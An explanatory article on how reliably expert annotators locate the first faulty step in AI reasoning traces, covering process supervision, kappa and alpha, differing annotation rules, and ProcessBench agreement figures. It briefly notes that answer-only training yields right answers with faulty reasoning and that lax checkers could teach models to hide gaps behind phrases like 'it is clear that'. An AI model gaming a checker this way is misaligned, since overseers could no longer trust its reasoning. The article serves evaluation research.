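# How reliably experts locate the first error in long reasoning

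## The task of finding the first error, and how agreement is measured

Error localization is the task of finding the step where written reasoning goes wrong. A teacher does it when marking an exam, and a referee does it when reading a proof. In the last few years it has also become paid work, because AI systems now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the researchers who train and test them want to know where the reasoning fails. The researchers divide the text into numbered steps, call the result a trace, and have people mark the errors. The marks serve as ground truth, the labels researchers treat as correct when they train or score an AI checker.

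Take a small problem. A coat costs 120 dollars after a discount of 20%. How much did the buyer save? Here is a trace that tries to answer it:

1. Let p be the original price in dollars.
2. The buyer pays 80% of the original price, so 0.8p = 120.
3. Dividing both sides by 0.8 gives p = 140.
4. The saving is the original price minus the price paid, which is 140 − 120 = 20.
5. The buyer saved 20 dollars.

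The original price was 150 dollars and the saving was 30. The error is in step 3, so the annotator should return 3. If every step had been correct, the annotator would have returned "no error". *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of labelled mathematical solutions, formally defines the task as returning the index of the earliest error in a solution with steps numbered 0 to n − 1, or −1 if all the steps are correct. The annotator therefore has n + 1 possible answers for a solution of n steps.

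### Why annotators stop at the first error

In step 4 of the coat problem, subtracting the price paid from the original price is the right method, and the arithmetic is correct, but the saving was not 20 dollars. The step is a carried-forward error, meaning that it is sound in itself but relies on an earlier wrong step. One annotator might pass it because the inference is valid, and another might fail it because the number is false, without either having misread it. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error for this reason. Their example is a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3 and then does flawless algebra on the wrong value. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, likewise had their annotators skip every step after the first wrong one.

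This dispute cannot arise before the first error, because there is no earlier error to carry forward. Annotators still disagree on other points, such as whether a missing justification is an error, and different projects settle such cases by different rules.

Another reason to stop at the first error is that labeling later steps takes extra work. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, without an answer key, deciding whether a solution is correct already means looking for its first mistake.

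### Process supervision

Researchers began collecting such labels to learn whether an AI system should get feedback on its final answer only (outcome supervision) or on each step of its reasoning (process supervision). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), working at the AI company DeepMind, ran the first full comparison on a natural-language task in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school word problems. Their annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and identified the first step with a major mistake. The researchers then labelled every earlier step "correct" and that step and all later ones "incorrect". The 1,560 annotated solutions yielded 9,856 step labels.

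One misplaced annotation can mislabel several steps. If the first error is in step 2 but the annotator names step 5, then steps 2, 3 and 4 all enter the training data with the wrong label.

Uesato and colleagues used the step labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They found that the two kinds of supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers but different rates of faulty reasoning. Among solutions with the right answer, they reduced the share with a faulty step from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. They concluded that low rates of faulty reasoning require either step-level feedback or a reward model that imitates it.

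Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI scaled the idea up with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from a much harder collection. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. The process reward model trained on these labels gives each step a probability of being correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. When the researchers used this score to choose among many attempts at each problem, the chosen attempt was right for 78.2% of the problems in a test set, well above the result with a model trained on final answers.

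To join the main phase of labelling, each candidate also had to work through 30 control questions and match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. For each question, the researchers had marked "which steps are reasonable to label as incorrect", wording that allows more than one acceptable answer.

Human step labels are expensive, and much work since then has tried to do without them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists the main approaches as automated labelling, reward models for AI agents whose actions researchers judge by eventual outcomes, and checkers trained with formal verification tools. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that most of the automatic methods require the correct final answer.

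### Three questions about one trace

Researchers can ask an annotator whether the final answer is right, whether the trace contains an error, and which step is the first error. These questions are easy to confuse, but the answer to one often doesn't determine the answers to the others.

Tyen and colleagues print a trace in which a model sorts the words "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. The model drops "hypochlorite" from the list in step 4 but gives all four words in the right order in step 5, so the trace contains an error in step 4 even though its answer is right. They also collected 300 traces for a set of logic puzzles. Only 45 reached the right answer, but annotators found a mistake in 294, so at least 39 of the right answers came with faulty reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) used harder material, labelling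 the final answer and the first false step separately in 237 physics solutions. They found 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step.

In a correctness judgment, an annotator chooses between two options, deciding whether the answer or the argument as a whole is right without having to say where any error lies. In localization, an annotator who has found an error picks the step where it first occurs, so there are as many options as steps. Two annotators can therefore be compared on location only for traces in which both found an error. For example, if raw agreement is 90% on correctness and 60% on location, the two figures come from different sets of traces and from choices with different numbers of options, so the gap is hard to interpret without correcting for chance.

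### The measures

Exact agreement is the share of annotator pairs who name the same step. Near agreement is the share who name steps within a stated distance of each other, and this distance varies a good deal between studies. Yeadon and colleagues use one step, while Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, use five, on logs of AI agents that average 156 steps.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. Write Po for the observed agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label, and Pe for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Then

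κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Pe is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items the first annotator gave that label multiplied by the share the second gave it.

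Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Here Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random among the items. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. The researcher can also choose how much weight to give each disagreement. A disagreement between steps 3 and 4 can count the same as one between steps 3 and 8, or the penalty can grow with the square of the distance between the steps.

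### An invented example

Suppose two annotators, A and B, read ten solutions of eight steps each and return the following.

| Solution | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 2 | step 2 |
| 2 | step 3 | step 3 |
| 3 | step 5 | step 5 |
| 4 | step 2 | step 2 |
| 5 | step 4 | step 5 |
| 6 | step 2 | step 6 |
| 7 | step 3 | step 7 |
| 8 | step 6 | no error |
| 9 | no error | no error |
| 10 | no error | no error |

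Agreement can first be measured on whether an error is present. A and B both find an error in seven of the ten solutions, only A finds one in solution 8, and neither finds one in the last two. They agree on nine of the ten, or 90%. A reports an error in 80% of the solutions and B in 70%, so chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / 0.38, about 0.74. Alpha is almost the same, at 0.75.

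Agreement on location is measured only on the seven solutions in which both experts found an error. They name the same step in four, so exact agreement is 4/7, or 57%. If each had picked one of the eight steps at random, they would have agreed one time in eight. Using 1/8 as Pe in the formula gives a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.51. In solution 5 they name adjacent steps, so near agreement (within one step) is 5/7, or 71%.

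One could also count all ten solutions, treating "no error" as another label. The annotators give the same label to six of them, so agreement would be 60%. This is higher than 57% only because it includes the two clean solutions. Published figures of this kind do not always use the same denominator.

### Chance depends on the length of the trace and on where errors fall

The chance rate of 1/8 in the example came from the number of steps. Two annotators who guess uniformly at random among n steps pick the same one with probability 1/n, so the same raw agreement means more on a long trace than on a short one. Yeadon and colleagues put the chance rate for their physics solutions at 15.1%, roughly what traces of six or seven steps would give. Their two sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between language models, matched exactly in 51.4% of cases. Correcting for chance gives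 an agreement score of about 0.43.

Near agreement also needs to be corrected for chance. On eight steps, two blind guesses fall within one step of each other 34% of the time. After correction, the 71% near agreement in the example becomes 0.56, only a little better than the 0.51 for exact agreement. The five-step window of Zhang and colleagues is strict enough on a log of 156 steps, where two blind guesses would fall within five steps of each other about 7% of the time. On an eight-step solution they would do so 91% of the time, so near agreement would provide almost no information.

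The assumption that guesses are spread evenly across steps is doubtful, because first errors are not evenly spread. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of them fell within the first four steps on their easier problems, and somewhat later on the harder ones. Annotators who have learned this, or who tire of reading, will favor early steps and agree more often by chance. If each annotator placed half of all choices on the same step and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, chance agreement would be 0.29 instead of 0.125, and correcting for it would reduce the example's 4/7 to 0.40. With A and B's actual choices, chance agreement is 0.20 and kappa is 0.46.

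It isn't obvious which baseline is right. If errors do come early, two careful readers will both name early steps, and a correction based on their choices will discount some agreement that came from careful reading. A baseline that treats every step as equally likely has the opposite fault, because it counts a shared habit of picking early steps as real agreement. A study that reports the raw agreement figure and the lengths of its traces at least lets the reader try both.

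The choice of distance in alpha can matter even more. On the seven location pairs, alpha is 0.48 if any two different steps count as equally far apart. It drops to 0.18 if the penalty grows with the square of the distance, because the annotators are four steps apart in solutions 6 and 7, and those two disagreements outweigh the rest.

### When nearly everything falls in one class

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was sound enough for breeding. They gave the same verdict on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. Of the 53 shared verdicts, 52 were "yes", and two examiners who say "yes" to nearly every dog will agree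 86% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was therefore barely above chance. Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data so that the shared verdicts split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", leaving the seven disagreements as they were. Agreement was still 88%, but kappa rose to 0.77.

This is often called the kappa paradox, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* treats it as a problem for all measures of kappa's type. But the low value reflects real disagreement on the rare class, which is presumably the one a breeder worries about. The two examiners gave nine "no" verdicts between them, but both said "no" to only one dog, and the 88% figure hides this.

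Step labels run into the same difficulty. When Uesato and colleagues tested their finished models, annotators judged whether whole traces were correct, and all the traces had right final answers. The annotators agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.80, which is what two annotators would reach if each passed about 89% of the traces. This skew explains part of the low kappa, though perhaps not all, and kappa alone can't separate the effect of errors being rare from that of errors being hard to spot. The researchers' explanation is that a wrong answer usually comes with a fairly clear mistake, whereas a flaw on the way to a right answer can be subtle.

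On the same project's training data, agreement on the first wrong step was 92%, with a kappa of 0.915. The two figures are close because annotators choosing among many steps would rarely agree by chance. So location is not always the harder thing to agree on. However, these were grade-school problems, and the annotators were carefully selected. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed a qualifying test, and the researchers then discarded the work of four who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. They note that this last filter slightly inflates the agreement figures because it used the same data.

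### Reliability and validity

All of these statistics measure reliability, which is whether annotators agree with one another. Reliability sets an upper limit on validity, which is whether they are right. If each trace has one true first error, two annotators who name different steps cannot both be correct. In the example, A and B differ on three of seven solutions, so at most eleven of their fourteen answers can be right, or 79%. In general, the average accuracy of a pair cannot exceed (1 + exact agreement) / 2. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because A and B might have chosen the wrong step all four times they agreed.

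Experts sometimes agree on a label that is wrong. Zheng and colleagues kept a label only when three experts gave the same one, and in under 1% of cases the experts agreed that every step was correct although the final answer was wrong. The researchers discarded those solutions. Tyen and colleagues report alphas between 0.979 and 0.998 on four simple tasks, close to the maximum. Yet in the arithmetic set, 255 traces had a wrong answer and annotators found a mistake in only 238 traces, so they passed at least 17 traces with wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been correct, because the grading required an exact match and could have rejected a right answer in an unexpected format. A higher alpha probably would not have exposed the rest, since the annotators already agreed almost completely.

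Annotators share reference material as well as training. Uesato and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, and Lightman and colleagues gave theirs the final answer. This help keeps annotators from misunderstanding a problem and probably improves most labels, but it also gives them all the same source of mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues warn that access to the reference answer may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reach it. The reference may also be wrong, in which case annotators who trust it can agree on an error that isn't there. Of 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically defective.

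To measure validity, researchers need some knowledge of the error from a source other than the annotators. For example, they can insert an error on purpose and see who finds it. Even then, whether an answer is right depends on the rule for what counts as an error. In the coat problem, step 3 is the first error under any sensible rule. If step 2 had contained a true but unexplained claim, an annotator would have marked step 2 under one rule and step 3 under another.

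## What annotation rules count as an error

Annotators' written guidelines on what counts as an error differ considerably between projects. The invented trace below has four faults that show the differences. The problem is to find the sum of all positive integers n for which n² + 45 is a perfect square.

1. Let n² + 45 = m², where m is a positive integer.
2. Then n must be even.
3. Write n = 2k. Rearranging gives (m − 2k)(m + 2k) = 45.
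4. There are only two ways to write 45 as a product of two positive integers, 1 × 45 and 5 × 9.
5. That is wrong, because 3 × 15 is also 45. There are three ways.
6. The factors 1 and 45 give n = 22, and the factors 3 and 15 give n = 6.
7. The sum of all the solutions is 22 + 6 = 26.
8. The answer is 26.

The correct answer is 30. The factors 5 and 9 give a third solution, n = 2, which the solver leaves out in step 6. The sum in step 7 is also wrong, since 22 + 6 is 28. The claim in step 4 is false, but the solver withdraws it in step 5. The claim in step 2 is true, but the solver gives no reason for it. (An odd square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so if n were odd, n² + 45 would leave a remainder of 2, and no square does that.) The solution depends on this claim, because from step 3 onward the solver considers only even n.

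### Gaps and errors

Step 2 makes a true claim without justifying it. Zheng and colleagues count some gaps of this kind as errors. Besides mathematical, logical and conceptual errors, their guidelines list completeness errors, described as "missing crucial conditions, constraints, or necessary justifications that affect the solution's validity". One annotator could mark step 2 as an error on this basis, because the solver needs the claim to justify ignoring odd numbers. Another could accept it, because adding the proof would not change any later line.

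Zheng and colleagues also encouraged annotators to go beyond the list and use their own expertise. They did not ask annotators to record the type of each error, because they thought sorting errors into types was intractable. As a result, the labels don't show whether an annotator objected to a false statement or to a missing reason.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter standard. Experts labelled all 1,860 steps of 200 AI solutions to recent olympiad problems. Each conclusion had to follow from earlier correct steps. If the solver used a theorem, the annotator had to check that its assumptions held and that the solver had stated and applied it correctly. An "unfounded logical leap" was an error, and annotators had to record every error "no matter how minor", so Step 2 would probably fail under these rules.

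But the same guidelines are more lenient about "hand-wavy" arguments, such as a remark that the second case is similar to the first. The annotator must check whether the earlier argument carries over, and if it does, the step presumably passes even though the solver never wrote the argument out. The annotator therefore supplies part of the proof, and the guidelines do not specify how much. Greater expertise could make this problem worse, because experts fill small gaps without noticing them. An expert who sees at once why n is even, for example, may not regard step 2 as a leap.

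Yeadon and colleagues chose the opposite rule for their physics solutions. Their annotators looked for the earliest step that asserts something false about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solver's earlier reasoning. A plausible but unsupported claim did not count as an error, nor did an omitted derivation unless what followed it was wrong. Step 2 passes under this rule. But the annotator still has to know that the claim is true, which for a hard claim can take as much work as proving it.

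Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, graded the seriousness of a fault instead. Their experts scored whole AI-written proofs of university-level problems on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complete and correct, with a proof of everything that is not common knowledge |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing edge case or a point without full justification |
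| 0.75 | One small mistake that does not spread through the proof |
| 0.5 | Several small mistakes, or a medium-sized one that affects other parts |
| 0.25 | A large early mistake that invalidates the rest, or small mistakes throughout |
| 0 | No proof, or a completely wrong one |

Gonzalez and colleagues wanted the scale to separate fundamental logical failures (0.25) from expository oversights (0.9). Those are easy to tell apart, but choosing between 0.9 and 0.75 is harder. That choice determines whether a proof passes, because passing requires a score of at least 0.9.

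One of their problems concerns a network in which every set of exactly half the points has many neighbors. To use this fact on a larger set, a solver must first choose a subset of it containing exactly half the network's points. If the solver skips this step, a grader following the rubric awards 0.9 if the solver clearly intended it, and 0.75 if the solver seems to believe that the fact applies directly to larger sets. The same omission can therefore pass or fail, depending on what the grader thinks the solver had in mind. It isn't obvious how to determine this when the solver is a language model.

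Gonzalez and colleagues also prepared two rubrics for each problem. The expert rubric permits implicit steps that are trivial to a specialist, while the course rubric calls for the step-by-step derivations a lecturer would expect. Step 2 would probably satisfy a number theorist, but a student might lose a mark for it. Whether a step counts as a gap depends on the intended reader, and an annotator can't tell who that is from expertise alone.

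Another option is to record the type of each fault and let later users decide which types to count. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues did this in *Phantom Recall* (2025) for 50 AI answers to logic puzzles, with separate labels for conclusions that go beyond the evidence, unsupported assumptions, and errors carried over from earlier steps. But annotators need to apply the types consistently. Yeadon and colleagues tried an error-type label in their pilot study and dropped it because about three quarters of the judgements fell into two of the categories.

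### Where to place an omission

Every statement in step 6 is true, but the solver never deals with the factors 5 and 9, and an annotator has to decide which step to mark as the error. It could be step 6, where the reader expects this third case, step 7, where the solver first treats two solutions as all of them, or step 8, where the solution ends without the missing case.

Pandit and colleagues wrote two rules for proofs that miss a case. If the proof as a whole misses a case, annotators mark the last step, because there is "no concrete step to mark". If the derivation of a stated intermediate result misses a case, annotators mark the step that states the result and any later steps that depend on it. The example given is a proof about all real numbers that treats positive and negative numbers separately, but covers only the integers among the positive ones. The annotator marks the step that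 concludes the positive case.

An annotator following these rules would mark the omission in the invented trace at step 7 if the sum counts as an intermediate result, and at step 8 if the missing case belongs to the proof as a whole. Neither reading puts it at step 6. Yeadon and colleagues have no separate rule for omissions, but their definition leads to step 7, because "The sum of all the solutions is 22 + 6" would be false even if the solver had added correctly. Zheng and colleagues list missing conditions as errors, but they don't specify in their published definition which step to mark.

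In logs of AI agents, the choice of rule can move the label much further. Zhang and colleagues describe a 162-step run in which one agent tells another to write a new parser, a program that reads structured text, but doesn't say to connect it to an existing function. Under their rule for such handoffs, annotators mark the instruction if it already contains the error and the recipient carries it out without fixing it, so the label is step 27. A later failure to catch the omission does not change the label. An annotator who treated the omission as a missing case in a proof would mark the last step, 134 steps later.

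### Mistakes that the solver later corrects

Yeadon and colleagues would count the false claim in step 4 as an error, even though the solver corrects it at once and nothing later depends on it. They do not penalize exploration itself, so a solver may propose an approach, test it and abandon it. But a false statement made while exploring still counts, such as faulty algebra that leads the solver to reject the approach. They settled this rule after the pilot study, in which exploration was the largest single source of disagreement.

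Yeadon and colleagues also gave their annotators an example in which the first false step is not the most damaging one. In step 2, a solver writes that a body falls from height 2R, although the problem says R, and then uses 2R consistently. In step 7, the solver makes a separate mistake about a relative displacement, which determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2. They did not ask annotators which step was most responsible for the answer because that would require a second judgement, about causes, which they considered less reliable.

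This decision had a large effect on which solutions counted as containing an error. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, eight had an error that the solver either repaired or made while exploring. In seven, the false claim was a side remark, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not change the requested answer. Only two contained a substantive failure in the argument for the answer. If the researchers had counted only failures of that kind, 22 of the 24 would have counted as error-free.

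Zhang and colleagues do ask annotators to judge causes. They study only failed runs and look for the earliest step that introduces a decisive error, meaning one that is relevant to the failure and that the agents never repair. Annotators exclude steps that only carry out, pass on or reveal an existing error, so step 4 of the invented trace does not count.

It can be hard to tell whether a repair is complete. In one run, a travel-planning agent treats nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. The agents later correct the budget, but only for food and activities, so the lodging error remains decisive. Zhang and colleagues note that other benchmarks of agent failures target different points, such as when failure becomes inevitable or when an error first becomes visible. In the invented trace, the solver could still recover until it gives the answer, so failure is arguably not inevitable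 until step 8.

Annotators for *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) labeled every step of 1,000 agent runs as correct and effective (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or incorrect or harmful (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable steps that achieve little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable. Agents often have to learn about their surroundings by trial and error, and Fan and colleagues did not want to penalize them for it.

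They also have an error-propagation rule, under which every step that depends on an earlier error gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an independent task. The step that makes the correction can get +1. Pandit and colleagues likewise mark carried-forward errors as wrong.

When Fan and colleagues had AI systems label the same runs, they wrote a more detailed prompt. It tells the systems to judge each step only by the information available at that point, but it also allows a label of 0 for an incorrect statement that no later step relies on. These two instructions are hard to follow together, because a labeler has to read the later steps to know whether they rely on the statement. Step 4 of the invented trace is false and should get −1 when judged without hindsight, but a labeler who has read the later steps and seen that it is harmless could give it 0.

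In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) argue that annotation shouldn't stop at the first error, because models that write long chains of reasoning often correct themselves. They argue that a process reward model learns nothing about recovery if everything after the first error is treated as wrong. Under their rules, a step that builds on an error is wrong, but one that corrects it or starts a new, sound approach is right.

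Yang and colleagues print an 11-step solution to a problem about which of five runners had the second highest average speed. In step 5 the model computes 4 / 2.5 as 0.625 instead of 1.6. It uses this value in steps 6 and 7, and in step 8 it "rechecks" the value and confirms it. It finds the mistake in step 9 and reaches the right answer. They label steps 5 to 8 as wrong and the rest as right. Yeadon and colleagues' rule would give step 5 as the label, while an annotator looking for an unrepaired error would find none.

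Yang and colleagues also tested three existing process reward models on solutions that reached the right answer. The models accepted 98%, 79% and 93% of the solutions without errors, but only 88%, 27% and 59% of those in which the solver had made a mistake and corrected it. Yang and colleagues see the lower acceptance rates as a weakness, which they are if a corrected solution counts as correct. But if the task is to find the first false claim, a model may be right to flag such a solution.

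### Cutting the text into steps

The researchers who prepare a trace also decide where each step begins and ends. Zheng and colleagues found line breaks a poor guide, because some of their solutions had many short, incomplete steps and others had long paragraphs that combined several pieces of reasoning. They worried that this would make it hard to apply a common standard, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. The model altered the content of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers discarded those whose final answer had changed.

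Yang and colleagues also divided steps by meaning instead of by line breaks, aiming for one distinct unit of reasoning per step. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treated every sentence as a step. In their data, roughly 17% to 19% of steps only restated a clue or an earlier finding. Pandit and colleagues had the models mark their own steps while writing, and dropped solutions that had only a few long, dense steps. Zhang and colleagues kept the steps of each agent log as recorded.

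These choices can change which step is wrong, and even whether there is an error. If steps 4 and 5 of the invented trace were one step, it would contain both a false claim and its correction, and many annotators would probably accept it. If steps 6 and 7 were one step, annotators wouldn't need to decide which of them the missing case belongs to. Larger steps can therefore raise exact agreement without anyone reading more carefully.

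In the travel-planning run, the agent made its pricing mistake in one output, but the log divides that output into five steps, 73 to 77, each recording a different property. The reference label is step 73, where the mistake first appears. The property that the agents eventually chose is in step 74, so an annotator who picked that step would count as disagreeing with the label despite having understood the failure.

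### One trace under five rules

The table applies the main rules to the invented trace. The rows for Fan et al. and Zhang et al. are extrapolations, because both groups wrote their rules for agent logs.

| Source of the rule | First error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | 2 | The solver gives no support for the claim that n is even |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2 or 4 | Annotators may differ on whether the missing proof affects validity |
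| Yeadon and colleagues | 4 | The claim is false, and the later correction makes no difference |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 or 7 | Step 4 is incorrect, but may count as neutral because nothing relies on it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 or 7 | Both the missing case and the false sum contribute to the wrong answer |

Even the last rule, which is about the cause of failure, does not identify a single step. Correcting the addition alone would give 28, and so would adding the missing solution to the wrong sum. An annotator looking for the earliest contribution to the failure would choose the omission in step 6. But the solver could still have included n = 2 in step 7, and an annotator who requires a false statement would choose that step. All of these annotators would agree that the final answer is wrong.

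### What each kind of rule suits

Strict rules suit proofs. Pandit and colleagues modelled theirs on mathematical competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks. A solver can hide the hardest part of a problem behind a phrase like "it is clear that", and if the AI checker accepts this, training may teach a model to write such phrases. The annotator of a new proof may also be unable to tell whether an unsupported claim is true, which makes it difficult to apply a rule that counts only false claims as errors. Strict grading is slow, though, and each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review.

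A strict rule can also hide the most important error. If an annotator stops at step 2 of the invented trace, the label doesn't record the false sum in step 7. Labelling every step doesn't solve this if correct work based on an earlier error is still marked wrong. Steps 3, 6, 7 and 8 all depend on step 2, so they would all be marked wrong, and the labels wouldn't distinguish the false sum in step 7 from the correct algebra in step 3.

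Lenient rules avoid many arguments about style. Physicists routinely skip derivations, and if annotators had to object to every omission, they would fill the dataset with complaints about presentation. A rule that counts only false claims works well for checking whether a model has written something untrue. However, it lets a solver pass after asserting the central claim of a proof without any argument, provided the claim is true.

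The decisive-error rule is more useful than either for debugging an agent, because an engineer has little reason to fix a mistake that the agent already repaired. But it only works on a finished run whose outcome is known, so it can't directly provide labels for a monitor that has to judge steps as they happen. A neutral label is better suited to such a monitor, and to training agents that need to explore.

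Researchers who score AI checkers against annotators' labels need to give the checkers the same rule the annotators used. Pandit and colleagues gave their annotators detailed guidelines, but their prompt asking AI checkers to grade each step is much shorter. It defines an incorrect step as one that has incorrect content, is inconsistent with the problem or earlier steps, or is based on an earlier error. It does not mention missing justifications or missing cases. A checker that passes a true but unsupported claim has therefore arguably followed its prompt, but it loses credit if the annotator marked the claim as a leap. This mismatch probably explains only part of the checkers' poor results, since the weaker ones passed nearly every step.

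## What step-labelled datasets of mathematics and science record about agreement

Researchers who build datasets of labelled steps usually have several people label each trace, and many publish how often those people agreed. In the projects below, the researchers wanted a clean dataset rather than a measure of reliability, so they discarded disputed traces, had annotators discuss them, or checked only part of the data. Interpreting a published agreement figure therefore requires knowing the procedure that produced it.

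### Agreement in ProcessBench

ProcessBench has one of the most informative records of agreement. Zheng and colleagues took problems from four public test sets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (which go up to olympiad level). Twelve open models wrote the solutions. The researchers kept 3,400 of these, with equal numbers of right and wrong final answers in each set: 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three.

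The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an examination and a tutorial. They only had to find the first error in a solution, not solve the problem themselves. Even so, they told the researchers that they hesitated when they were unsure how a correct solution would go, and this affected their speed and the quality of their labels. The researchers then gave them reference solutions, while still telling them to check every step. The agreement figures therefore describe experts who had a reference solution, and experts without one would probably agree less often.

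Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more, one at a time, until three labels matched. They discarded the solution if no three of the five labels matched, for example when two annotators chose step 2, two chose step 4 and one found no error. They discarded about 30% of solutions overall.

The table gives the share of the remaining solutions on which the first three annotators were unanimous.

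| Problem set | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Annotators agree less as the problems get harder, and on every set they agree much less when the solution contains an error. On Omni-MATH, 26.6% of the solutions with an error needed all five annotators.

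The figures don't support reading the gap between the two columns as the gap between judging correctness and locating an error. When a solution contains an error, annotators can disagree about whether it is there as well as about where it is. If two annotators name step 3, the third may name step 5 or find nothing wrong, and Zheng and colleagues count both cases the same way. Carelessness also affects the columns differently, because an annotator who misses everything returns "no error", which adds to agreement on a clean solution and reduces it on a faulty one.

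Length probably explains some of the fall in agreement from the top of the table to the bottom, because annotators have more steps to choose from in a longer solution. The solutions with an error averaged 5.3 steps on GSM8K, 6.8 on MATH, 8.9 on OlympiadBench and 8.6 on Omni-MATH. But annotators agreed less on the Omni-MATH solutions than on the OlympiadBench ones, even though the Omni-MATH solutions were slightly shorter.

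### Agreement before the discards

The table leaves out the solutions that the researchers discarded, which are the ones the experts disputed most. The level of agreement before their removal can be estimated.

Weighting each row by its number of solutions, the first three annotators were unanimous on 54% of the 2,221 solutions with an error and 88% of the 1,179 without one, or 66% of all 3,400. A solution discarded for lack of three matching labels can't have been unanimous at the start. So if the 3,400 are 70% of the solutions the annotators saw, they were initially unanimous on about 46% of all the solutions they saw (0.66 × 0.70).

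This estimate assumes that the 30% is a share of all the solutions given to annotators, and that nearly all the discards were due to disagreement. The second assumption looks safe, because the other reason for a discard at this stage, a wrong final answer with no error marked, accounted for under 1% of cases. The 30% is rounded, but a true rate from 27% to 33% would keep the estimate between 44% and 48%.

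Unanimity among three annotators is a stricter test than agreement between two, because when three split two to one, one of the three pairs still agrees. The published figures don't show how the first three annotators split on every solution, but they imply that the average pair gave the same label to between about 50% and 64% of solutions, counting "no error" as a label. The upper figure assumes that every solution without a unanimous label began with a two-to-one split, and the lower figure assumes that as few as possible did. These annotators were experts with doctoral-level training, and each had a reference solution. If each solution has only one correct label, then even at the upper figure, at most 82% of first-round labels were correct.

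If every annotator had independently had a 77% chance of labelling each solution correctly, three annotators would all have been right on 46% of solutions, which matches the estimate above. But only about 8% of solutions would still have lacked three matching labels after five annotators, and the share actually discarded for this reason was about 30%. Disagreement was therefore concentrated in some solutions, perhaps because the mathematics was hard to follow, or because a missing justification could reasonably count as an error or not. In the second case, a sixth or seventh annotator might not have resolved the disagreement.

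### Right answers with a faulty step

Zheng and colleagues kept a fixed number of solutions with correct answers, so their labels also show how often such solutions contained a faulty step.

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

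The rate was higher on harder problems for every model, and no model stood out. Zheng and colleagues see this as a limitation of training that rewards a model only for its final answer.

The shares also affect how to read the agreement figures. An annotator who checked only the final answer and marked every right-answer solution "no error" would be correct on 96.5% of those from GSM8K. Several annotators doing this would agree with one another almost perfectly without reading the steps. On Omni-MATH they would be correct on only 48%, so high agreement there is better evidence of careful reading.

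Agreement may also be low on hard problems because more of the faulty solutions reach the right answer, and an error that doesn't change the answer is likely to be harder to spot. Solutions with right answers make up 3% of the faulty solutions from GSM8K but 34% of those from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues don't report agreement separately for faulty solutions with right and wrong answers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

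The true shares may be somewhat higher than the published ones. Annotators agreed less often on solutions with an error, so discarding solutions they disagreed on probably removed more faulty solutions than clean ones. But ProcessBench counts some missing justifications as errors, and counting only false statements would give lower shares. The models were open ones available in 2024, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

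### Projects that report higher agreement

Several other projects report agreement well above these levels. Tyen and colleagues built BIG-Bench Mistake from traces of simple reasoning tasks. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) covers multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages. *AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains labelled reasoning about audio clips, and *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers science and logic.

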